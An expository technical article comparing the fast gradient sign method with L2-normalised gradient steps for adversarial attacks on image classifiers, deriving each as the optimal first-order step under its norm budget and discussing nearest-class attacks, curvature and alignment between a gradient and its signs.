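# Sign-of-Gradient and L2 Attacks on Image Classifiers: Why the Sign Step Can Be Weaker

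## Classifiers, input gradients and perturbation budgets

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks. Someone who knows the internal workings of such a network can make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this kind of manipulation an evasion attack because the attacker alters the input to a trained model rather than interfering with its training.

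An attacker can find a damaging perturbation with little computation by calculating how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel changes. The attacker can then change each pixel in proportion to its rate, or use only the signs of the rates and move every pixel up or down by the same amount. Using only the signs discards the relative sizes of the rates, but whether this weakens the attack depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation.

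### From pixel values to a gradient

For a classifier, an image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. It is convenient to call each of these numbers a pixel value, whatever its colour, and to scale them so that 0 is darkest and 1 is brightest. The network sends the list through layers of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and the last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

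$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the first class.

The cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, is the usual measure of how wrong that answer is, and it depends only on the probability $p_y$ of the true class $y$. If the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.41. If the third is, the loss is 2.41. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the average loss over many labelled pictures, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The attacker's goal is a wrong answer, which a higher loss does not guarantee. As long as the loss stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the true class holds more than half the probability and the answer is still right, so an attack can raise the loss considerably on some pictures without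 causing any errors.

The attacker uses backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, to find which way to change each pixel. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. In training, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. When continued back to the input, it gives the derivative with respect to each pixel value. These $d$ derivatives form the input gradient, $g$. One forward pass and one backward pass compute all of them, however many pixels there are.

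For a linear classifier, whose scores are $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, the input gradient has a short formula:

$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y$$

Brightening a pixel raises the loss when the classes' average weight on that pixel, counted by their current probabilities, exceeds the true class's own weight. Deep networks have no such tidy expression, but the numbers mean the same thing. If $g_i = 3$, then raising pixel value $i$ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. For a perturbation $\delta$ that touches many pixels the effects add up to the inner product $g \cdot \delta$, the first-order gain:

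$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

The approximation is good close to the original picture and gets worse further out, because the gradient itself changes along the way.

All this assumes that the attacker has the network's weights. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with complete knowledge of the architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST studies it because it tests a system against the worst case.

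### The size of a perturbation

Without some limit on the perturbation the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit is a budget, the largest size a perturbation may have, and size here means a norm. Take a perturbation of just four pixel values, $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0, 0.12)$. Three norms matter:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, here 0.12.
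- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0144} = \sqrt{0.0169} = 0.13$.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, $0.03 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.19$.

A budget marks out a region around the original picture. If pictures had only two pixel values, an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ would allow every point in a square with sides of $2\varepsilon$, and an L2 budget of $c$ would allow every point in a disc of radius $c$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, draw the squares around a scatter of data points to show what resistance demands: the line that separates two classes must bend around every square, where before it only had to miss the points. With three pixel values the square becomes a cube and the disc a ball, and the names stick for any number of dimensions. (In both cases the attacker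 must also keep each value between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer a picture.)

The ball extends equally far from the picture in every direction, but in high dimensions the cube extends much farther towards its corners than towards the centres of its faces. The centre of each face lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from the picture, and each corner lies at distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. With 784 pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, so at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the face centres are 0.25 away and the corners are 7 away. An attacker who can reach the corners can therefore make a change with a large Euclidean length, provided it is spread thinly over all the pixels.

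### Three datasets and a score

Most of the relevant measurements come from three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 values per picture. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. ImageNet is much larger. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined ImageNet classifiers that take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and divide probability among 1,000 classes.

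Budgets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are often given as fractions of 255, because an 8-bit image stores each value in steps of 1/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogues 186 classifiers built to resist attack. The standard tests it draws on allow an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate test on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 budget of 0.5.

The score is accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures the classifier still gets right after the perturbation. A lower score means a stronger attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate. If they count it only over pictures the classifier got right before the attack, accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For example, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy facing an attack with a 96% success rate has an accuracy under attack of 95% × 4% = 3.8%.

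Attacks also differ in how much computation they use. A single-step attack computes the input gradient once and takes one step. An iterative attack takes a small step, computes the gradient at the new point, and steps again. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. AutoAttack, now the usual benchmark, is a fixed set of four attacks.

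Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to these stronger attacks. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network with no defence classifies 94.78% of clean pictures correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *AGC* (2026) reports that PGD also reduces the average accuracy of CLIP, a newer kind of model that links pictures with text, from 53.2% to 0.4% over eight datasets.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. It helps a good deal. The four adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues keep between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, by an average that Bunzel puts at 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the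 dataset and budget.

### Where the sign step came from

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. NIST's history mentions work from 2004 on evading linear spam filters. Modern attacks date from 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently used gradients to search for damaging inputs. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest perturbation, in L2 norm, that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer while all pixel values stay in range. The perturbations they found were tiny, and larger random noise did far less harm.

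The search was also too slow to run on every picture during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula, $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This sign step moves every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, which lands on a corner of the cube.

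The formula came from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly, when many people suspected the cause was extreme non-linearity. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights whose average absolute size is $m$. If the attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, each input contributes 0.005 on average, and 784 of them contribute 3.92. The L-infinity norm of the change stays at 0.1 however many inputs there are, while the effect on the sum grows with their number.

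The argument holds $m$ fixed as the number of inputs $n$ grows, which favors its conclusion. Common initialization schemes scale the weights roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$. For an ImageNet-sized image, that is still a factor of 388.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers try to keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. For example, the rectified linear unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a network made of these units is piecewise linear. If the linear pieces are large enough, a perturbation designed for a linear model should also work on a deep network.

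*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tests the sign step on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on the grounds that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and people can still read the digits easily after such a change. A simple softmax classifier then gets 99.9% of the digits wrong, and a deeper network gets 89.4% wrong. The paper's best-known picture, reproduced in *Detecting Reliable Instances for Learning* (Hoffman, 2021), shows a panda that an ImageNet network recognises with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step of 0.007, the network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

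Because the step took so little compute, adversarial training became practical. A deeper network trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed digits got 17.9% of the attacked digits wrong, down from 89.4% without adversarial training. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at each pixel. The error under attack was still 86.2%, even though these random changes have the same L-infinity and L2 norms as a full sign step. Random signs are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so their average first-order effect on the loss is zero.

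*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the sign step as the field's most widely used method of adversarial evaluation.

### Equal in which norm?

Two perturbations of the same size can therefore do very different amounts of damage. In a lecture, Goodfellow (2017) made a similar point about appearance with three perturbations of one picture, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One changed the picture's class, one was random noise that left the class unchanged, and one turned the picture into rubbish.

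Whether two perturbations are the same size also depends on the norm. The earlier perturbation $(0.03, -0.04, 0, 0.12)$ and a flat one, $(0.065, 0.065, 0.065, 0.065)$, both have an L2 norm of 0.13. But the first has nearly twice the L-infinity norm, 0.12 against 0.065, while the flat one has the larger L1 norm, 0.26 against 0.19. If the input gradient is $(1, -1, 0, 3)$, the first raises the loss by about 0.43 and the flat one by about 0.20, so the flat one looks weak when the two are matched by L2 norm. Matching them by L-infinity norm instead means nearly doubling the flat one, which then raises the loss by about 0.36 and closes much of the gap.

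A budget also doesn't determine how an attack distributes its changes across the image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, held the L1 budget fixed and forbade large changes to any single pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. The sign step spreads its change as evenly as possible, while a step along the gradient puts most of it where the gradient is large. The damage they do at equal size has to be compared separately for the L∞ cube and the L2 ball.

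## The best single step under each budget

Close to the original picture, the first-order gain $g \cdot \delta$ approximates the true rise in loss well and is much easier to maximise. The attacker computes the input gradient once, treats it as constant, and finds the perturbation within the budget that maximises $g \cdot \delta$. A linear function keeps rising in the same direction, so unless the gradient is zero, the best perturbation uses the whole budget and lies on the boundary of the allowed region. The best perturbation is different for the cube and the ball because their boundaries are different.

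To see the difference, suppose an image has four pixel values and its input gradient is $g = (3, 1, 1, 1)$, so the loss is three times as sensitive to the first value as to any of the others.

### Deriving the sign step

An L-infinity budget gives every pixel value its own allowance of $\varepsilon$. Moving one pixel does not reduce how far another may move, so the attacker can settle each pixel separately. Pixel $i$ contributes $g_i \delta_i$ to the gain, and this is at most $\varepsilon |g_i|$, which it reaches when the pixel moves the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign. Adding up the pixels gives

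$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i \le \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1, \qquad \text{with equality at } \delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the sign step in the same way, by linearising the loss around the picture. The size of a derivative determines how much its pixel contributes, but not how far the pixel should move, because moving one pixel less does not allow the attacker to move another pixel more. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives the step $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and a gain of $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$.

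If the derivative with respect to a pixel is exactly zero, changing that pixel gives no first-order gain. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, set sign(0) to 0, which leaves such pixels unchanged.

The attacker must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If the sign step would raise a pixel from 0.95 to 1.05, the best available move is to stop at 1, and the other pixels move as before. Clipping the sign step to this range therefore still gives the best perturbation to first order.

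### Deriving the L2 gradient step

Under an L2 budget the pixels draw on a common fund. The squared changes must add up to no more than $c^2$, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. The inner product has a geometric form that gives the answer directly:

$$g \cdot \delta = \|g\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 \cos\theta \le c \, \|g\|_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The gain is largest when the angle is zero and the length is $c$, which makes the best perturbation $\delta = c \cdot g / \|g\|_2$.

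Under an L2 budget, the attacker does better by spreading the change over many pixels than by putting it all on the pixel with the largest derivative, because the budget limits the sum of the squared changes. Increasing a pixel's change from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001 to that sum, while increasing it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.0021. The best step is the one where a slightly larger change to any pixel would give the same gain per unit added to the sum, which happens when the changes are proportional to the derivatives.

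Dividing by $\|g\|_2$ gives the step length $c$ on every picture, while the length of an unnormalised gradient step varies between pictures. The division fails if the gradient is zero, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) do this in their attacks on networks that predict brain responses to pictures.

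The limits on pixel values cause more trouble for the L2 step than for the sign step. If a pixel reaches 0 or 1 before completing its move, part of the L2 budget goes unused, and the attacker could do better by changing the other pixels more.

In the four-pixel picture, the sign step has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$. The gradient has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, so an L2 gradient step of length 0.2 is about $(0.173, 0.058, 0.058, 0.058)$ and gains $0.2 \times 3.46 \approx 0.693$. This is more than the sign step's 0.6, so the gradient step is better under the L2 budget. But it moves the first pixel by 0.173, which exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.1 per pixel. Shrinking the whole step to fit that limit gives $(0.1, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033)$, which gains only 0.4, so the sign step is better under the L-infinity budget.

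### One rule for every norm

Both derivations are cases of a single rule. For any norm $\|\cdot\|$, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, use the standard definition of the dual norm:

$$\|u\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} u \cdot v$$

The dual norm of the gradient is the largest first-order gain that a perturbation of size 1 can achieve. With a budget of $s$, the largest gain is $s \|g\|_*$. Most norms in this field are Lp norms, which raise the absolute values of the entries to the power $p$, add them up and take the $p$-th root. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses Hölder's inequality to prove that the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The L2 norm is therefore its own dual, and the L-infinity and L1 norms are duals of each other.

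Lyu and colleagues also give the best step itself for a budget of $s$ in any Lp norm with $p$ above 1:

$$\delta_i = s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the L2 gradient step. As $p$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, which flattens the differences between pixels. In the example, the first pixel moves 3 times as far as each of the others at $p = 2$, 1.44 times as far at $p = 4$ and 1.04 times as far at $p = 32$. In the limit all four move by the same amount, which is the sign step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) compares the flattening factor to a high-pass filter, since at large $p$ it is close to 1 for every pixel except those whose derivatives are near zero.

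As $p$ falls to 1, the step puts the whole budget on the single pixel with the largest derivative. The table compares this step with the other two on the four-pixel picture. Its budgets follow the scaling that *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) recommends for comparing norms, which multiplies the L-infinity budget by $d^{1/p}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four pixels, this gives 0.2 for L2 and 0.4 for L1.

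| Budget | Gain of the sign step | Gain of the L2 gradient step | Gain of the one-pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| L2 norm of 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.693** | 0.6 |
| L1 norm of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | **1.2** |

The sign step gains the same amount under all three budgets because this scaling makes it fit each one exactly. The other two steps gain more as the budget allows the change to be concentrated in fewer pixels.

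Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same scaling to show that the choice of norm matters less than it might seem. If the derivatives have a typical size $a$, the best gain is about $\varepsilon d a$ under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$. Under the matching L2 budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, it is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \times \sqrt{d}\,a$, which is also $\varepsilon d a$. The two gains differ only by a factor that depends on how uneven the derivatives are. In the example, this factor is $0.6 / 0.693 \approx 0.87$, the cosine of the angle between $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ and $g$.

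McNeal and Ratan Murty's experiments are consistent with this. They used an L-infinity budget of 3/255 and an L2 budget of 5 on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, where a full sign step of 3/255 has an L2 norm of about 4.6. Their attacks took several steps rather than the one derived here, but the damage under the two budgets correlated at 0.97 across models, people and brain locations. When the budgets are scaled this way, attacks under the two norms expose much the same weaknesses.

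There is some disagreement about whether the L-infinity norm is a sensible choice. For small budgets, training a network on perturbed images amounts to penalising the dual norm of its input gradient, so training on sign steps penalises $\|g\|_1$ and training on L2 gradient steps penalises $\|g\|_2$. Lyu and colleagues call the L1 penalty unnatural because it treats directions unequally. For example, the gradients $(3, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(3.46, 0, 0, 0)$ have the same Euclidean length, but their L1 norms are 6 and 3.46. The objection is fair if Euclidean length is the right measure of a change, but weaker if the limit applies to each pixel separately. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a per-pixel limit by arguing that a classifier has no reason to react when every pixel changes by less than the precision of the camera or file format.

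### Where linearity comes in

The only approximation in either derivation is replacing the loss with $L(x) + g \cdot \delta$. Both derivations treat the norm constraints exactly, so each step is optimal for the linearised loss but only approximately optimal for the real one.

For a two-class linear classifier trained with logistic regression, the best step for the linear approximation is also the best step for the true loss. The loss is curved, but it depends on the picture only through one linear score and always rises as that score moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the score furthest also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this case on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. A sign step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and no other perturbation within that budget could have raised the loss on any of those digits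 more. With three or more classes, the step is no longer guaranteed to be the best, even for linear classifiers, because a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of all the classes at once.

For a smooth loss, the next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2} \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Halving the perturbation halves the first-order gain but quarters this term. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) uses this to prove that the loss after either step is below the maximum under its budget by at most order $\varepsilon^2$.

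That guarantee is weaker than it looks for the sign step on large images. The second-order term depends on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which for a sign step is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the distance to a corner of the cube. On an ImageNet picture, a sign step with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ has a Euclidean length of about 6, so it may end far from the point where the attacker measured the gradient.

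Mehouachi and Jabari make the role of curvature more precise for the L2 budget. If the loss is convex throughout the ball, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, its maximum lies on the surface. The best perturbation $\delta^*$ then satisfies

$$\delta^* = c \, \frac{g(x + \delta^*)}{\|g(x + \delta^*)\|_2},$$

where $g(x + \delta^*)$ is the gradient at the perturbed picture. The L2 gradient step uses the same formula with the gradient at the original picture, so it is the first guess in a search for $\delta^*$. If the gradient points the same way at both places, the first guess is already right. Otherwise the attacker can recompute the gradient and try again, and this process converges if $2c\|H\| / \|g\|_2$ is below 1. A single step is therefore most trustworthy when the budget is small, the curvature is low and the gradient is large. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the loss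 around CIFAR-10 training pictures became roughly convex within a few rounds of training.

The evidence on how linear real networks are is mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared first-order predictions with measured damage and found a close match, even for attacks that take many steps. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise linear networks and found that an image and its sign-step version lie on different linear pieces. The path between them also crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction, which the paper presents as a refutation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

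These findings can be reconciled because counting linear pieces shows how often the slope changes, but not by how much. A function with many small changes in slope can still be nearly linear. The count rules out the strict claim that a network is a single linear function over the whole step, but it doesn't show that the gradient is a poor guide to the direction of the step.

### The nearest rival class

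Both steps raise the loss, but the attacker wants the image misclassified, so another approach is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and the true class leads by a margin $m$. Let $h$ be the gradient of the rival's score minus the true class's score, and let $\|h\|_*$ be its dual norm. A perturbation of size $s$ can close at most $s\|h\|_*$ of the margin, so the smallest one that closes all of it has size $m / \|h\|_*$. Zhao gives this formula for the distance from an image to a linear decision boundary.

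Huang and colleagues extend the idea to many classes and to networks that are only approximately linear. They linearise the class probabilities $p_k$ around the picture. For each rival class $j$, let $m_j = p_y - p_j$ be the true class's lead and let $h_j$ be the gradient of $p_j - p_y$. To first order, a perturbation $r$ lets class $j$ draw level when $h_j \cdot r \ge m_j$. (In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues printed this inequality the wrong way round.) Their Proposition 1 gives the distance to class $j$ and the perturbation that covers it:

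$$\|r_j\| = \frac{m_j}{\|h_j\|_*}, \qquad r_j = \frac{m_j}{\|h_j\|_2^2}\, h_j \ \text{ for L2}, \qquad r_j = \frac{m_j}{\|h_j\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(h_j) \ \text{ for L-infinity}.$$

The attacker computes this distance for every rival and takes the smallest. No smaller perturbation can change the label, because at least one rival's score must first reach the original class's score. Reaching a more distant rival's boundary may not produce that rival's label, because another class may already score higher than both.

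The nearest class can depend on the norm. Suppose the four-pixel picture has two rival classes. Class A trails by 0.6 with $h_A = (3, 1, 1, 1)$, and class B trails by 0.64 with $h_B = (4, 0, 0, 0)$. Under the L-infinity norm, A is at a distance of $0.6/6 = 0.1$ and B is at $0.64/4 = 0.16$, so the attacker should aim for A and change all four pixels by 0.1. Under the L2 norm, A is at $0.6/3.46 = 0.173$ and B is still at 0.16, so the attacker should aim for B and change only the first pixel.

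This method can choose a better direction than the loss gradient because of how the loss gradient treats the rivals. The formula for a linear classifier's input gradient carries over to deep networks, with the gradient of each score, $\nabla z_k$, in place of the weights $w_k$. Rearranged, it is

$$g = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \, (\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y).$$

The loss gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their current probabilities. A rival with a fairly high probability can dominate the sum even if its score responds only weakly to the pixels, while a less probable rival with steeper derivatives may have a closer decision boundary. The nearest-class method chooses a single rival using both the score gap and how quickly that gap changes with the pixels. With only two classes there is only one rival, so the two methods give the same direction.

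The nearest-class method finds a better direction but takes more computation. The sign step and the L2 gradient step each need only one backward pass, because the loss is a single number. The nearest-class method needs the gradient of every class probability, which is ten gradients for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues estimate that this takes $K$ times as much computation for $K$ classes, so they used only the loss gradient when training networks on perturbed pictures.

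In their experiments, Huang and colleagues call the L2 gradient step Adv_Loss and the sign step Adv_Loss_Sign. They call the nearest-class method Adv_Alpha, after their symbol for the probabilities, and rescale its perturbation to fit a fixed budget, so only its direction matters. Their formulas for Adv_Loss and Adv_Loss_Sign are missing a minus sign. As written, they follow the gradient of the true class's probability, which would make the classifier more confident in the right answer. The loss gradient includes the minus sign, since $L = -\log p_y$ gives $g = -\nabla p_y / p_y$.

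In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) published much the same calculation in the same year, but they repeat it, linearising again at each new point until the label changes. They then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. On four networks for digits and CIFAR-10, this took 4 to 6 times as long as a sign step. The procedure is greedy, and they give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

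The other difference is that DeepFool can linearise the scores, whereas Huang and colleagues linearise the probabilities, which changes the estimated distance to the boundary. In a two-class linear classifier, a score difference of 3 gives the true class a probability of 95%. Linearising the scores then gives the exact distance, but linearising the probabilities overestimates it by a factor of $\sinh(3)/3 \approx 3.3$, because the softmax flattens out when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the direction is still right, and rescaling the step to a fixed budget removes the error in its length. With more classes, the error can differ between rival classes, so the attacker may target the wrong class.

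*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes DeepFool as very fast but low in quality, and offers a successor for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. The new attack also finds the nearest linearised boundary, but it accounts for the limits on pixel values when computing each step, and it biases the step towards the original image to keep the total perturbation small.

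## What the sign step loses at equal L2 norm

Under an L2 budget, the sign step differs in direction from the gradient, so it increases the classifier's loss less than a step of the same length along the gradient. The size of this shortfall depends on the angle between the two directions, which depends on how unevenly the loss responds to different pixels.

### The alignment of a gradient with its signs

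If none of the $d$ derivatives is zero, $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ has $d$ entries of size 1 and a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{d}$. A sign step with an L2 norm of $c$ therefore changes every pixel value by $c/\sqrt{d}$, and its first-order gain is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}} \; g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g) = \frac{c\,\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}} = A \, c\,\|g\|_2, \qquad \text{where } A = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

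The L2 gradient step gains $c\|g\|_2$. The sign step gains $A$ times as much, where the alignment $A$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ and $g$.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, derive the same cosine and illustrate it with a figure of two pixels with gradient $(0.5, 0.1)$. The sign vector is $(1, 1)$, which points 33.7° away from the gradient. The cosine of that angle is 0.83, so the sign step gains 17% less than a gradient step of the same L2 norm. They call this angle a bias in the attack, which is fair only under an L2 budget.

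The possible range of the alignment follows from an inequality in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020):

$$d\,\|g\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \|g\|_1^2 \;\ge\; \|g\|_2^2.$$

Dividing by $d\|g\|_2^2$ and taking square roots gives $1/\sqrt{d} \le A \le 1$. The alignment is 1 when all the derivatives have the same size and approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ when one is much larger than the rest. The worst-case angle is 45° for two pixel values and 88° for the 784 values of an MNIST digit. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) notes that the angle can approach 90° in high dimensions.

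Real gradients fall somewhere between these extremes. If $m$ is the mean of the absolute derivatives and $v$ is their variance, then

$$A^2 = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + v}.$$

The alignment depends only on the relative spread of the derivatives' sizes. Doubling every derivative leaves it unchanged, and so does moving the large derivatives to other parts of the image.

If the derivatives follow a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, their mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, so the alignment is about 0.80. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives an alignment of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The table lists these and other cases for a 784-pixel image. Its last column gives the L2 length a gradient step needs to match the first-order gain of a sign step with an L2 norm of 1.5.

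| Absolute sizes of the 784 derivatives | Alignment | Matching gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1.50 |
| Spread uniformly between zero and a maximum | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian entries | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Laplace entries | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 100 equal, the rest almost zero | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| One large, the rest almost zero | 0.04 | 0.05 |

### Where the budget goes

In the case with 100 important pixels, a sign step with an L2 norm of 1.5 changes each of the 784 pixels by $1.5/28 \approx 0.054$. The changes to the other 684 pixels account for 87% of the squared norm but add almost nothing to the loss. Changing only the 100 important pixels by 0.054 would gain nearly as much with an L2 norm of 0.54. An L2 gradient step of norm 1.5 changes each of those 100 pixels by 0.15, which gains 2.8 times as much as the sign step.

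For any gradient, a sign step of length $c$ has a component of length $Ac$ along the gradient and a component of length $c\sqrt{1 - A^2}$ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component has no first-order effect on the loss. For Gaussian derivatives, its length is $0.60c$, even though the sign step keeps 80% of the first-order gain from a gradient step of the same length.

Flattening the derivatives less severely loses much less of the gain. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that the best step for an Lp budget turns steadily further from the gradient as $p$ rises from 2 to infinity. If the 684 unimportant derivatives are a hundredth the size of the other 100, the sign step has a cosine of 0.38 with the gradient, while the best step for an L4 budget has a cosine of 0.88. The L4 step recovers most of the lost gain even though it still changes the unimportant pixels by about a fifth as much as the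 important ones.

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) compared the sign step with an unnormalised gradient step on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. For each direction, they searched for the smallest step that changed the label. They show one handwritten 9 that both methods caused the network to label as a 4. In the pictures of the perturbations, the sign step changed almost the whole image, including the blank background, while the gradient step's changes were more focused.

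Rozsa and colleagues devised a perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) to measure how much an altered picture still looks like the original. It aligns the two pictures to allow for small shifts and rotations, then compares their brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods. Identical pictures score 1. The gradient step scored 0.979 on the 9. Across digits attacked on three LeNets, the gradient step scored significantly higher than the sign step, even though its largest change to any pixel was noticeably greater. Taking signs also lowered the scores when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class.

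The gradient step on the 9 changed no pixel by more than 22 on a scale of 0 to 255. Rozsa and colleagues give its L2 norm as 0.196 per pixel. If that means the norm divided by the number of pixels, the step's L2 norm was about 0.60 with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. A full sign step with the same largest change would have a norm of about 2.4, four times as large.

However, PASS favours focused perturbations by design. Where the original picture is flat, any variation in the altered picture lowers the score, so PASS penalises speckles on a blank background. The comparison also matches the two steps at the first change of label rather than at equal L2 norm. On a photograph of a goldfish, both steps changed the label given by the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, but both altered pictures scored too low for Rozsa and colleagues to count them as adversarial.

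### Pixels with zero derivatives

The formula for $A$ holds when every derivative is non-zero. The sign step doesn't change a pixel whose derivative is zero, so that pixel uses none of the L2 budget. If only $k$ derivatives are non-zero, $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{k}$, and $k$ replaces $d$ in the formula.

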